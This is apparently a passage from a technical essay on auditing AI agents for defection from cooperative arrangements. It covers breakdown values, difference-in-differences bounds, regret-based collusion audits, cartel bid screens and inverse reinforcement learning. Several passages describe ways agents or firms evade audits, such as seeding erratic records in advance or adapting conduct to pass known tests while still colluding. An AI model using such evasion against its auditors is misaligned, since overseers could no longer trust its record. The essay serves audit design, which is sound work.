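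They get useful bounds by assuming that a hidden variable affected only one decision and that the analyst knows which one. In their example, doctors treating sepsis decide whether to give antibiotics on arrival, partly based on unrecorded conditions, and then follow standard protocols. In a simulation, the hidden variable changed the odds of the first decision by a factor of 5. Their method could still show that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed factor Γ up to 5.6. A simple bound, which multiplies or divides each outcome by Γ, could no longer show this at Γ = 1.75.

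In a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, the breakdown values were 2.78 for their method and 1.32 for the simple bound. All four figures assume that hidden variables affected only one decision, so they don't support a conclusion when those variables may have influenced every decision. Namkoong and colleagues note that handling even two to five affected decisions would need a different method, because the optimisation problem would no longer be convex.

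It is fair to assume one decision only if the agents in the log worked that way. A skipper who uses a private forecast to plan the season's fishing, then sticks to the plan, has made one decision with hidden information. The assumption doesn't fit a skipper who checks the water every morning and decides again each day.

The calculation that gave Λ = 1.64 covered any number of periods without this explosive growth. It limited the hidden variable's effect on a single transition and then used the resulting probabilities in the Markov chain. This is valid only if, once we know the state, the hidden variable's value in one period carries no information about its value in the next. Rawat describes sharp bounds for long horizons under this assumption. But the assumption fits water temperature poorly, because one cool month often follows another. If cool spells last for several periods, 1.64 is not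 a reliable breakdown value, and the auditor would do better to find temperature records and add temperature to the state.

### Comparison with unaffected agents

An auditor can avoid modelling the stock by comparing the accused agent with others that went through the same change. Suppose some boats carry observers, so they couldn't have broken the agreement unnoticed. After the climate changes, their harvest rises by an average of 7 tonnes per period, while the accused agent's rises by 12. Using this comparison, the auditor would attribute the extra 5 tonnes to defection.

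Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It rests on the assumption of parallel trends, which here means that the accused agent's harvest would also have risen by 7 if it had cooperated. In symbols,

observed excess = effect of defection + difference in trends,

and parallel trends sets the last term to zero. In reality, the accused agent's fishing ground may have warmed by a different amount, or its costs may have changed more than the others' did.

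The accused agent's conduct must also not affect the comparison boats. If they fish the same stock as the agent, its extra fishing leaves less for them. Their harvests then rise by less than they otherwise would have, so the excess overstates what the accused agent took.

A common check is whether the harvests moved in parallel before the change. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that such tests may lack the statistical power to detect differences large enough to matter. Even if the harvests moved exactly in parallel before the change, the assumption could still fail in the new environment, where the auditor needs it to hold.

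Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, use the earlier differences to limit the later ones, building on work by Manski and Pepper. Let δₜ be the difference between the two groups' trends up to period t, leaving out any effect of defection. The relative-magnitude restriction requires

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × the largest such change between consecutive periods before the environment changed.

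If the largest earlier divergence between consecutive periods was 2 tonnes, the new divergence can be up to 2M̄ tonnes. The effect of defection is then between 5 − 2M̄ and 5 + 2M̄ tonnes. The lower end reaches zero at M̄ = 2.5, so the accusation holds as long as the new divergence is less than 2.5 times the largest earlier one.

An excess of a given size supports the accusation less the later it appears. Suppose the auditor finds the same excess of 5 tonnes one period later. The trends have had two periods to drift apart, so the total divergence can be 4M̄, and the breakdown value is only 1.25. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) gives the rule that the allowance at period h is h times as large as in the first period, and the allowance for an average over the first h periods is (h + 1)/2 times as large. An average excess of 5 tonnes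 over two periods would therefore have a breakdown value of 1.67.

The auditor may also know the direction of the error. If the accused agent's ground suffered more from the warming than the others' did, a cooperating agent's harvest there would have risen by less than 7. The effect of defection is then at least 5, whatever the value of M̄.

### When trends drift steadily

The relative-magnitude restriction suits occasional shocks, such as a storm that hits one fleet but not another. Rambachan and Roth's smoothness restriction suits differences that build up gradually. It limits how much the slope of the difference in trends can change from one period to the next:

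|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M.

If M is 0, the earlier trend continues in a straight line. Suppose the accused agent's harvest had grown by 2 tonnes more than the others' in every earlier period, because its crew was steadily getting better at finding fish. The straight line then accounts for 2 of the 5 tonnes and leaves an effect of 3, with a range of 3 − M to 3 + M. The accusation fails at M = 3, because the agent's extra growth could then have risen from 2 tonnes a period to 5, which would account for all 5 tonnes.

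The same excess of 5 tonnes would be very weak evidence one period later. The straight line would account for 4 tonnes, leaving 1 tonne unexplained. A change of slope in the first period carries over into the second, so the allowance would be 3M, and the accusation would fail at M = 1/3.

To choose M, the auditor needs some idea of how quickly the slope of such trends can change, because M is in the units of the harvest, whereas M̄ is a multiple of something in the record. If the earlier divergences had alternated between 2 tonnes in one direction and 2 in the other, M would have to be at least 4 to fit the past, and the relative-magnitude restriction would then be a more natural choice.

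These calculations treat the tonnages as exact. If the excess of 5 has a standard error of 1, its ordinary 95% interval runs from about 3 to 7, and the breakdown value of M̄ falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. The largest earlier divergence is also an estimate, and Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals account for the error in both.

The documentation for HonestDiD, the software that implements their method, uses the example of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It compares insurance coverage in states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 and states that did not. At M̄ = 1.5, the 95% interval for the first-year effect runs from 0.9 to 8.0 percentage points, and at M̄ = 2 it just includes zero. In contrast, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) finds an effect on the number of daily Reddit comments that can no longer be distinguished from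 zero at M̄ = 0.30, so a new divergence less than a third as large as the worst earlier one could account for it.

### When a high breakdown value misleads

M̄ measures the new divergence against past ones, so when past divergences were small, any excess looks robust. Suppose both groups' harvests rose by 12 tonnes in every period before the change. Afterwards the comparison boats' harvest rises by 7 and the accused agent's by 12 again. The earlier divergence is zero, so the relative-magnitude restriction allows no new divergence, and no value of M̄ can overturn the accusation. But the accused agent has carried on exactly as before, so the accusation depends entirely on the comparison boats having slowed down for reasons that also applied to the accused agent.

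*Beyond Pretrends* (Leavitt, 2026) makes this objection to benchmarks based on earlier trends. An auditor can use either the comparison boats' harvest in the same period or the accused agent's own harvest in an earlier period to predict how the agent's harvest would have changed. Leavitt measures possible violations of parallel trends by the largest difference between the comparison group's prediction and the alternatives. Here the predictions are 7 and 12 tonnes. They differ by 5 tonnes, which equals the whole excess, so the breakdown value by this measure is 1.

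Leavitt's measure will often be too pessimistic for an auditor. A cooperating agent is supposed to respond to the changed environment, so its past behavior is a bad guide to what it should do now. But a large disagreement is a good reason to find out why the comparison boats slowed down. If they slowed down because their observers enforced a new rule that didn't apply to the accused agent, the comparison is worthless.

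Pooling agents can also hide earlier trends in some of them. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a pooled estimate of 6.7 log points, or about 7%, that passed the relative-magnitude test even when the test allowed violations larger than the entire visible earlier trend. But some groups in the pool had been diverging steeply before the change, and without them the estimated effect was close to zero. The smoothness restriction had the opposite problem on the same data, because it was too loose to support any conclusion.

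An auditor investigating several agents should therefore check each agent's earlier trend separately. If one fleet was already pulling away from the comparison boats and another was falling behind, the average of the two could still look parallel to the comparison boats' trend.

### Two assumptions at once

Several assumptions may be wrong at once, so a separate breakdown value for each can give a false sense of safety. Masten and Poirier propose a breakdown frontier, which marks the combinations of errors at which the conclusion just fails. They call the set of smaller combinations, where the conclusion still holds, the robust region.

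For the shared stock, let p be the error in persistence and q the error in recovery, both in the direction that clears the agent. The baseline is (0.4 − q)/(0.6 + p − q), which equals 55% when

0.55p + 0.45q = 0.07.

| Persistence too high by | Accusation fails if recovery is too high by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 |
| 0.05 | 0.094 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 0.127 | 0 |

An auditor who varied one probability at a time would report breakdown values of 0.127 and 0.156. If both probabilities are wrong at once, errors of about half that size are enough to overturn the conclusion. Along the frontier, an error of 0.01 in persistence does as much damage as an error of 0.012 in recovery, so better data on persistence would help slightly more if both are equally easy to measure.

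The two parameters can have different units. Masten and Poirier apply the method to the wages of former child soldiers in northern Uganda, asking what share of people would earn more because they had served. One parameter measures how far service was from random. The other is the share of people who might not keep their rank in the wage distribution. Assuming that everyone keeps their rank is like the assumption that determined Alice's score in the drug trial. Weak claims about the share who benefited held even when both assumptions failed. Some stronger claims held when ranks changed, but only if service was close to random.

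Fenaroli uses a frontier to combine parallel trends with a second assumption of difference-in-differences, that nobody reacts to a change before it happens. An agent planning to defect might harvest less just beforehand to leave more fish for later. Its harvest in the last period before the change would then be unusually low, and part of the later 12-tonne rise would only be a return to normal.

Suppose the agent held back by 1 tonne in that last period, and that the largest earlier divergence, of 2 tonnes in the agent's favour, occurred in the same period. The excess due to defection falls from 5 tonnes to 4. The divergence in trends must have been 3 tonnes, because the agent's holding back hid 1 tonne of it. The lower bound is now 4 − 3M̄, and the breakdown value falls from 2.5 to 1.33. If the agent held back by 2 tonnes, the breakdown value is 0.75.

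The earlier record alone can't separate these explanations. Fenaroli points out that the divergence observed before a change is the sum of any difference in trends and any change in anticipation, so many combinations fit the same data. But allowing for anticipation doesn't always weaken the conclusion. If the agent's harvest had fallen by 2 tonnes relative to the others just before the change, and the auditor could establish that the fall was entirely deliberate, there would be no earlier difference in trends for M̄ to multiply, and the effect would be exactly 3 whatever the value of M̄.

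### Choosing a value for the parameter

The main objection to all these methods is that the data don't determine the parameter. The log can't be used to determine Λ because it doesn't record the hidden variable, or M̄ because nobody observed what the accused agent would have harvested if it had cooperated. A critic could say the auditor has only replaced a guess about the environment with a guess about how wrong the first guess is.

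The auditor doesn't need the exact value of Λ, only which side of the breakdown value it falls on. If the breakdown value is 4.5, people who think Λ is 1.2 and people who think it is 3 can agree on the verdict. If the breakdown value is 1.64, their estimates fall on opposite sides of it, so they have to argue about Λ.

Past changes can then help show which side is more plausible. Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the change as after it. The excess of 5 tonnes passes that test in both the first and second periods. But ordinary periods may be a poor guide to a change of climate. Earlier disruptions when nobody had reason to suspect defection, such as a fuel shortage or a new net regulation, would be a better guide.

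Suppose there were three past changes, and the accused agent's harvest diverged from the comparison boats' by 1, 3 and 4 tonnes. A divergence of 5 tonnes would be larger than any of them. If the new change is the same kind of event as the old ones, so that each of the four is equally likely to have produced the largest divergence, the chance that the new divergence exceeds 4 tonnes is 1 in 4. The chance that it reaches 5 tonnes is at most 1 in 4, but could be close to that. The auditor would need 19 past changes to lower this limit to 1 in 20 in the same way. The evidence is weaker still one period later, because a divergence of 2.5 tonnes in each of two periods would explain the same excess, and two of the three past changes produced more than that in a single period.

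Fenaroli uses the date of an announcement to separate anticipation from differences in trends. Medicare Part D, which covers prescription drugs for older Americans, became law in December 2003, but coverage didn't begin until January 2006. Before the announcement, people had no reason to put off buying drugs, so any difference between the age groups was a difference in trends. Fenaroli assumes that this difference grew no faster between the announcement and the start of coverage than it had before, and attributes the rest to anticipation. People eligible for the new benefit appear to have spent less while they waited. Allowing for this makes the estimated rise in drug spending less robust, but the finding still holds if the trends diverge again by as much as the largest earlier divergence. An auditor could use the same method if the agents learned of a change on a known date.

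To gauge how much a hidden variable might matter, Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the estimated odds of an action change. If leaving out the season changed the odds of holding back by a factor of at most 1.3, and leaving out the fuel price changed them by less, a hidden variable would have to change the odds more than either of these to reach Λ = 1.64. Where a randomised experiment exists, they also use it as a check. In a study of job training, eligibility was assigned at random, which gave separate bounds on the programme's effect. They chose the smallest Λ at which their own lower bound was no higher than the experimental one.

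These benchmarks don't limit the parameter by themselves. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that comparing a hidden variable with recorded ones establishes nothing definite about the hidden one, unless the analyst makes the strong assumption that they are alike. The vitamin C study left out the stage of the disease, which matters a great deal to survival. People usually record what they think is important, which is some reason to expect hidden variables to be weaker, but not if the accused agent's operator decided what to log.

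The accused agent can also influence a benchmark based on its own past. If its harvest had once diverged from the others' by 6 tonnes instead of 2, the breakdown value for the excess of 5 would be 0.83 instead of 2.5. An agent that expected an audit could make its harvest erratic in advance and later blame any excess on its usual variation. The auditor can guard against this by measuring how far the comparison boats diverged from one another during past changes, which the accused agent could not control.

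## When the agent's costs and information are unknown

A cooperating agent acts on its own costs and information, which often only its operator knows. Economists have studied this problem most thoroughly in collusion cases, where a competition authority sees a firm's prices or bids but not its costs or its information about the market.

In those cases the reference policy is to compete, and the authority accuses firms of cooperating to keep prices high. Bounding still works, because the authority can ask whether any plausible costs and information would make the conduct innocent. But the charge is too much cooperation rather than too little, so the defense changes. A seller accused of colluding argues that its costs forced it to charge a high price, while the defense for a boat accused of defecting is that its costs made restraint too expensive.

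### Calibrated regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, treat a seller as competing if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces. They use an example with two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. Each buyer values each seller's good at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both cost more than they are worth to the buyer. If seller 1 charges p₁ and seller 2 charges p₂, which is at least as high, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

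x(p₁) = (1 − p₂²)/2 + p₂ − p₁.

A seller's regret is the extra profit per round it could have made by charging a different price while its rivals charged what they did. Suppose seller 1 charges 0.60 and seller 2 charges 0.65. Seller 1 then sells to 34% of buyers and earns 0.1694 a round. At 0.50 it would have sold to 44% and earned 0.1755, so its regret is about 0.006.

Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price that the seller used:

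R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ E[(σ(p) − c) xₜ(σ(p)) − (p − c) xₜ(p)]

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost and xₜ(p) is the share of buyers the seller would sell to at price p in round t. The expectation E is over the prices the seller's algorithm might have chosen in that round. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example 0.60 with 0.50 wherever 0.60 occurs.

Replacing each price separately deals with private information. In a variant of the example, seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as seller 2. This earns it 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 the best single price would have earned. Best-in-hindsight regret, a simpler measure, compares the seller only with single fixed prices, so it doesn't detect a mistake. But seller 1 would have earned 0.191 if it had charged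 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

The auditor doesn't need to know what seller 1 knew about its buyers, because any information that a seller acts on shows up as differences in its prices, and information that it ignores doesn't affect them. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller could escape their test by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less, or by acting as if its costs were higher than they are.

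Best-in-hindsight regret can fail even when nobody has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller manipulates another that uses a common type of learning algorithm. Both sellers profit by charging more than the competitive price in a fixed share of rounds, yet each seller's best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero. Calibrated regret can't shrink to zero for both sellers while they keep prices above the competitive level.

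The regret calculation holds rivals' prices in each round fixed and leaves out how the rivals would have reacted later. Collusion audits leave this out deliberately, since a seller that keeps its price high only to avoid punishment by its rivals is colluding by this definition. An auditor of a cooperative arrangement, however, still needs a model of how the stock and the other agents would respond, because restraint often benefits an agent only through those later responses.

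### The audit step by step

The 2025 audit needs a record of the seller's price in each round, the share of buyers who bought, and the probability that the seller's algorithm gave each possible price. The audit has four steps.

1. Estimate demand at every price in every round. For the price the seller posted, the auditor divides the share sold by the probability of posting that price, and for other prices that it might have posted the estimate is zero. If the algorithm posts 0.50 a tenth of the time and sells to 44% of buyers when it does, the estimate is 4.4 in a tenth of the rounds and zero in the rest, which averages to 0.44. For a price that the algorithm had no chance of posting, the auditor uses the estimate for the next lower price that it might have posted, because raising a price doesn't attract buyers. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.
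2. Calculate the regret from these estimates. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement, then adds up the gains. The result estimates the pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the data.
3. Repeat the calculation for every cost in the range the auditor considers plausible, and keep the lowest result. This is easy to compute, because the gain from swapping one price for another changes in a straight line as the assumed cost changes.
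4. Add a margin for sampling error, and pass the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is a threshold the auditor has chosen.

With enough data, a seller will very probably pass if its pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r, and will very probably fail if its pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost.

The audit therefore counts missing data against the seller and unknown costs in its favour. An auditor using the three-way verdict would return "undetermined" in many of these cases, so assigning each kind of doubt to one side is a choice about the burden of proof. Hartline and colleagues defend counting missing data against the seller on the grounds that the seller can supply the data itself, at little cost, by occasionally trying other prices.

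A small gap in the data can make an honest seller fail the audit. In the example market, the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose seller 1 charges 0.50, as it should, and sometimes tries all the other multiples of 0.05 except 0.45. The auditor has to assume that 0.45 would have attracted as many buyers as 0.40 did, which was half of them. At its true cost, seller 1's pessimistic regret is 0.015, although its actual regret is close to zero.

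The 2024 version of the audit could pass a seller only if its algorithm had some chance of posting every price in every round. The 2025 paper proves that no fixed method can recover the true regret from every record with gaps. An auditor can require at most that a method not understate the regret, and the 2025 method gives the lowest estimate that meets this requirement as data accumulate.

The audit evaluates what happened in one run, not the algorithm itself. If an algorithm flips a coin to decide whether to collude, and the result is to compete, the seller passes even if the auditor knows about the coin. Hartline and colleagues prove that observable data can't support a verdict on the algorithm. Similarly, a log of harvests can show that an agent kept to the reference policy, but not that it would have done so in other seasons.

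### A cost that makes collusion look competitive

Hartline and colleagues tested what happens when the auditor doesn't know the seller's cost. They simulated the example market with two sellers that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The sellers could charge any of 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95 and tried a price at random 1% of the time. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each.

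| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Price in the most profitable equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Profit per round in that equilibrium | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Price that Q-learning usually reached | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Profit per round at that price | 0.169 | 0.122 |

Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor using a threshold of 0.006 would flag the seller if they knew the true cost, but would clear it if they considered any cost up to 0.3 plausible.

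By the demand formula, if seller 2 charges 0.65 and prices have to be multiples of 0.05, then 0.60 is the most profitable price for a seller with any cost between 0.21 and 0.31. A seller with a cost of 0.1 that charges 0.60 therefore looks exactly like an honest competitor with a cost of 0.25. The breakdown value of the cost is roughly 0.21, so to accuse seller 1, the auditor has to establish that its cost was below that value, which is about twice its true cost of 0.1.

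More data would have made a higher cost look like a better explanation for seller 1's prices. Excluding the losses from trying random prices, seller 1's regret disappeared over longer runs at an assumed cost of 0.25, but not at its true cost. Both algorithms used the true costs and still arrived at prices that suited higher ones.

These comparisons leave out the margin for sampling error. Every seller would have failed if it had been included. There are 19 prices, and the algorithm posts most of them only about once each in 1,900 rounds. At 95% confidence, the formula therefore gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, while no seller can earn even 1 per round. Reducing the margin to 0.006 would take about 600 trillion rounds. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and the estimates may be far more accurate than it implies, but Hartline and colleagues accept that for now the method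 suits online markets with very many transactions.

They recommend investigating the seller and its market to narrow the range of costs, and suggest that regulators could require pricing software from outside vendors to log the costs that users enter. The operator of a fishing agent could log fuel prices and repair bills in the same way, ideally before anyone accuses the agent of wrongdoing.

An auditor can also require that a single hourly cost be consistent with all of a boat's decisions. Suppose an agreement requires boats to use the outer grounds unless the trip would cost more than 100. The auditor knows how long each trip would have taken but not the boat's cost per hour. A boat that stayed in when the trip took 5 hours has an excuse only if its cost is above 20 an hour. An auditor who looked at that day alone would accept the excuse. But if the same boat went out on a day when the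 trip took 8 hours, that cost would mean it spent more than 160 on a trip it was free to skip. This doesn't prove that its cost was low, because the outer grounds may have been unusually rich that day, but the excuse now depends on there being some such reason for the longer trip.

### Bids that no cost or information explains

Some conduct is incompatible with competition whatever the firm's costs were and whatever it knew. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) looked for such conduct in about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national ministry auctions for public works in Japan. Firms submit sealed bids in these auctions, and the lowest bidder gets the contract at the price it bid. For every bid, the researchers calculated how far it was above or below the lowest rival bid, as a share of the reserve price (the most the buyer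 will pay). Surprisingly few bids won or lost by a very small margin.

If nobody else bids close to the winner, the winner could have asked for more and still won. To see what competition requires, let W be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of b, and W′ its chance if it raises the bid by a share ρ. With a cost of c, raising the bid must not increase its expected profit:

W′[(1 + ρ)b − c] ≤ W(b − c).

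Rearranging gives

W′/W ≤ (b − c)/[(1 + ρ)b − c] ≤ 1/(1 + ρ).

The last step holds because the fraction in the middle is largest when the cost is zero. A firm with no costs loses the most by missing a contract, so it has the most reason to avoid a higher bid. Even for that firm, bids that are 1% higher must win at least about 1% less often. The inequality holds for each bid given what the firm knew at the time, so it also holds on average over all the firm's bids. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know the firm's costs or what information it had.

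Suppose a firm won 300 contracts. If it was competing, raising all its bids by 1% should have lost it at least about three of them. The chance that a competing firm would have kept all 300 is at most about 5%, assuming the auctions are independent. In parts of the Japanese data, raising bids slightly would have lost the firms almost no contracts.

The data also suggest that firms should have bid less. Chassang and colleagues calculate that a 2% cut would have multiplied the number of wins by about 4.5 in the municipal auctions and 4 in the national ones. But the cut would have raised profits only if the firm's margin was above roughly 2.6% of its bid, so this evidence depends on costs. Only the test based on raising bids works without any limit on costs.

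Both tests assume that winning a contract doesn't change a firm's future costs. If costs fall with practice, a contract can be worth more than the profit on it, which is like having a negative cost. A competing firm might then bid cautiously enough to fail the test. The tests therefore allow for any information structure but not for every kind of competition, and Chassang and colleagues warn that a firm can fail without having colluded.

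Other evidence does point to collusion. The Japanese competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and in three of them the gap around the winning bid disappeared once the investigation began. The fourth group, which made pre-stressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seems to have kept colluding for some time.

Comparing near-ties also avoids the need to know costs. In some of the national auctions, every bid was above a secret reserve price, so the firms had to bid again. If the two lowest bids were almost equal in the first round and the firms were competing, each should have had a roughly even chance of being lowest in the second. Chassang and Kawai (2025) report in *Collusion in Public Procurement* that the lowest bidder in the first round stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, however close the first bids were. The firms in second and third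 place swapped about half the time, as competing firms would. A cost difference large enough to explain the 95% would not have produced a near-tie in the first round.

Chassang and Kawai also describe a check against a known cartel. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed that each school district's existing milk supplier would keep the contract. Among nearly tied bids in that area, winners were much more likely than losers to be the existing supplier. Outside the area, narrow winners and losers were about equally likely to be the existing supplier, and the test correctly found no sign of collusion.

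### Safe tests

A test can do harm even if no innocent firm ever fails it, because colluding firms may exploit it. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a competition authority penalises every firm if the winning bid suddenly jumps, since a jump may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed.

Suppose two firms have no costs, the reserve price is 1 and their discount factor is 0.4. If they share the contracts at the full price, each expects to earn 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, in total. A firm that slightly undercuts the other earns almost 1 at once and nothing after that, because a price war follows. Undercutting is more profitable, so the cartel can't last. Once the authority announces its test, a price war also leads to a penalty, because the winning bid falls from 1 to 0. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm will undercut,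 and the test will have made the cartel possible.

Ortner and colleagues call a test asymptotically safe if a competing firm's probability of passing approaches 1 as the data grow, whatever the other firms do and in every environment the authority considers possible. Such a test does almost no harm to competing firms. Cartel members also can't use it to threaten each other, because any member can leave and pass by competing. Combining two safe tests is still safe if the authority investigates firms that fail either one. If only one of the tests is safe, the combination is safe as long as the authority investigates only firms that fail both.

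Fining every boat when the stock collapses would not be safe in the corresponding sense, because a boat that holds back can't stop the others from overfishing. A test of each boat's own conduct can be safe if a boat that follows the reference policy is almost sure to pass.

Ortner and colleagues show that a cartel that survives a safe test will usually have adapted to pass it, so passing doesn't prove that a firm competes. The test may still limit what the cartel can gain. For example, if preparing a bid is expensive, competing firms will rarely bid almost the same amount, so the authority can safely flag firms whose bids are often very close. In a simple case with two firms, the most profitable cartel has both bid the reserve price every time, which fails this test. To pass, they sometimes have to let the winning bid fall below the reserve price, and for some discount factors the lost profit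 is enough to end the cartel.

### How firms responded to a test

The close bids may be missing because regulators often screen for auctions with unusually close bids, and a cartel could avoid being flagged by telling its members to keep their bids apart. Ortner and colleagues found the gap in about 400 auctions held in the city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found signs of collusion. Winning bids very close to the reserve price were also rare, as they would be if the cartel were trying to avoid detection. Ortner and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and another paper by some of them proposes instead that a mediator helps the cartel coordinate its bids.

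An experiment gives stronger evidence that firms adapt. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, studied Japanese auctions in which each bid's score is its quality divided by its price and the highest score wins. Their main test also uses near-ties, where winners and losers should on average have asked the same price if they are competing. In a cartel, a low-quality firm whose turn it is to win has to bid low, and a high-quality firm that has agreed to lose has to bid much higher. Out of about 4,000 firms, they picked 240 whose bids looked clearly non-competitive by this test or a related one.

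In February 2019 they wrote to 107 of these firms, chosen at random in groups that often bid together. The letters explained the tests and showed each firm its own results. Among the firms that received letters and had failed the main test, narrow losers asked 2.0% more than the winners on average before the letters. Afterwards the difference was 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the firms that received no letter, the difference fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. About 5% of the possible ways of assigning the letters would have shown such a large relative fall by chance. On the related test, the change was not statistically significant.

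If the firms had started competing, prices should have fallen, but winning bids stayed at around 95% of the reserve price and the quality of the winners' proposals didn't noticeably improve. Losing bids from firms in the group with letters were now more often above the reserve price, which guarantees that a bid will fail. Such bids get the lowest quality mark, so they don't count as near-ties and the test can't use them. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms were probably still colluding and had learned to hide it.

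This kind of hiding leaves evidence of its own. A firm that bids above the reserve price has in effect dropped out of the auction, and competition authorities already treat that as a warning sign. Using several tests together makes adapting to them harder and less profitable. An auditor of AI agents should still give less weight to a pass once the agents or their operators know how the test works, and should also check whether the harm has stopped, because in the Japanese auctions contract prices were more informative than the test.

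A failed test seldom decides a case either. According to Chassang and Kawai, suspicious bids alone are often not grounds for legal action in the United States, partly because the law punishes agreements to fix prices but not unspoken coordination. Most of the evidence prosecutors can use comes from cartel members who confess in return for leniency.

### Inferring what the agent wants

The auditor could try to infer the agent's aims from its conduct, instead of asking which costs would excuse it. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would explain an observed policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses two obstacles. Different reward functions can lead to the same policy, so the agent's aims are only partially identified. The method also needs a behavioural model of how the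 agent's aims lead to its actions, and for people that model will always be wrong to some extent. The paper derives exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

A wrong environment model causes further errors. Suppose restraint means giving up 10 tonnes now, and the auditor believes that this raises the chance of a healthy stock next period by 0.4. If the agent fishes freely, the auditor infers that a healthy stock is worth less than 10/0.4, or 25 tonnes, to it. But if restraint really raises the chance by only 0.1, and the agent knows this, fishing freely implies only that a healthy stock is worth less than 100 tonnes to it. An agent that valued a healthy stock at 60 tonnes would therefore fish freely, and the auditor would wrongly judge it careless.

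A small error in the model can hide a large difference in aims. Suppose two agents are alike except that whenever the second one holds back while the stock is healthy, it gains 1 if the stock stays healthy and loses 4 if it doesn't. The auditor believes the stock stays healthy with probability 0.8, so the gain and loss cancel out on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0), and the auditor predicts that the two agents will behave identically. If the true probability is 0.75, the second agent loses an average of 0.25 each time it holds back. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 400, the auditor would make the same prediction, but the average loss would be 25. An error of 0.05 in one probability can therefore hide a difference of any size, unless the auditor has an independent reason to rule out such extreme rewards.

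Skalse and Abate mention several related results. In 2021, Viano and colleagues studied wrong environment models and proposed an algorithm intended to withstand them better. Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that being wrong about which options an agent had is sometimes catastrophic for the inference. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann considered learning both an agent's aims and its way of pursuing them from the same data, and proved that if the learning method favors simple explanations, some useless answers will always fit the data too.

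Inferred aims are therefore a weak basis for an accusation. The auditor doesn't need them, because defection means departing from the reference policy in a way that harms the arrangement, whatever the agent wanted. Aims do matter for other purposes, for example predicting what the agent will do next, and the change of environment can help identify them. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Cao and colleagues showing that observing an agent in several environments can narrow down its possible rewards. An auditor with records from before and after the change can rule out any aim that explains the agent's behavior in only one environment, but may rule out the true aim if either environment model is wrong.

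## Weighing false accusation against excused defection

An auditor who judges an agent against a range of baselines can still falsely accuse it, by finding defection when the agent only adapted, or excuse a defection, by failing to find one that occurred. Enlarging the ambiguity set makes false accusations rarer and excused defections more common.

### How the ambiguity set fixes both error rates

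Suppose the fishery's auditor must either accuse or clear the agent, and wants to accuse an innocent agent at most 5% of the time. Take a single model in which restraint keeps the stock healthy 66.7% of the time. If the agent is innocent, the stock will be healthy in less than 62.8% of 400 independent observations only 5% of the time, so the auditor accuses below 62.8%. With a set of models, the 5% limit has to hold under all of them, so the auditor calculates the threshold from the model with the lowest healthy rate under restraint. The table applies this rule for independent errors of up to 0, 0.05 and 0.1 in persistence and recovery.

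| Largest error admitted | Lowest baseline | Auditor accuses below | Chance of catching a defector that produces 55% | Chance of accusing an innocent agent whose true baseline is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 62.8% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 58.3% | 54.3% | 39% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 45.9% | 0.01% | 5% |

The defector's harvesting keeps the stock healthy 55% of the time in the long run, but a cooperating agent would have kept it healthy more often. The innocent agent follows the reference policy, but the new climate is so harsh that restraint keeps the stock healthy only half the time.

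An auditor who trusts the model completely catches almost every such defector, but also accuses almost every innocent agent in the harsh climate. An auditor who allows for errors of 0.1 protects the innocent agents but misses the defectors. An auditor who allows for errors of 0.05 misses most of the defectors and still accuses 96% of the innocent agents. The 5% limit fails in that last case because the harsh climate lies outside the set.

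Moving the threshold would not help. The innocent agent in the harsh climate leaves a worse record than the defector in a milder one, so any threshold that flags the defector will flag the innocent agent even more often.

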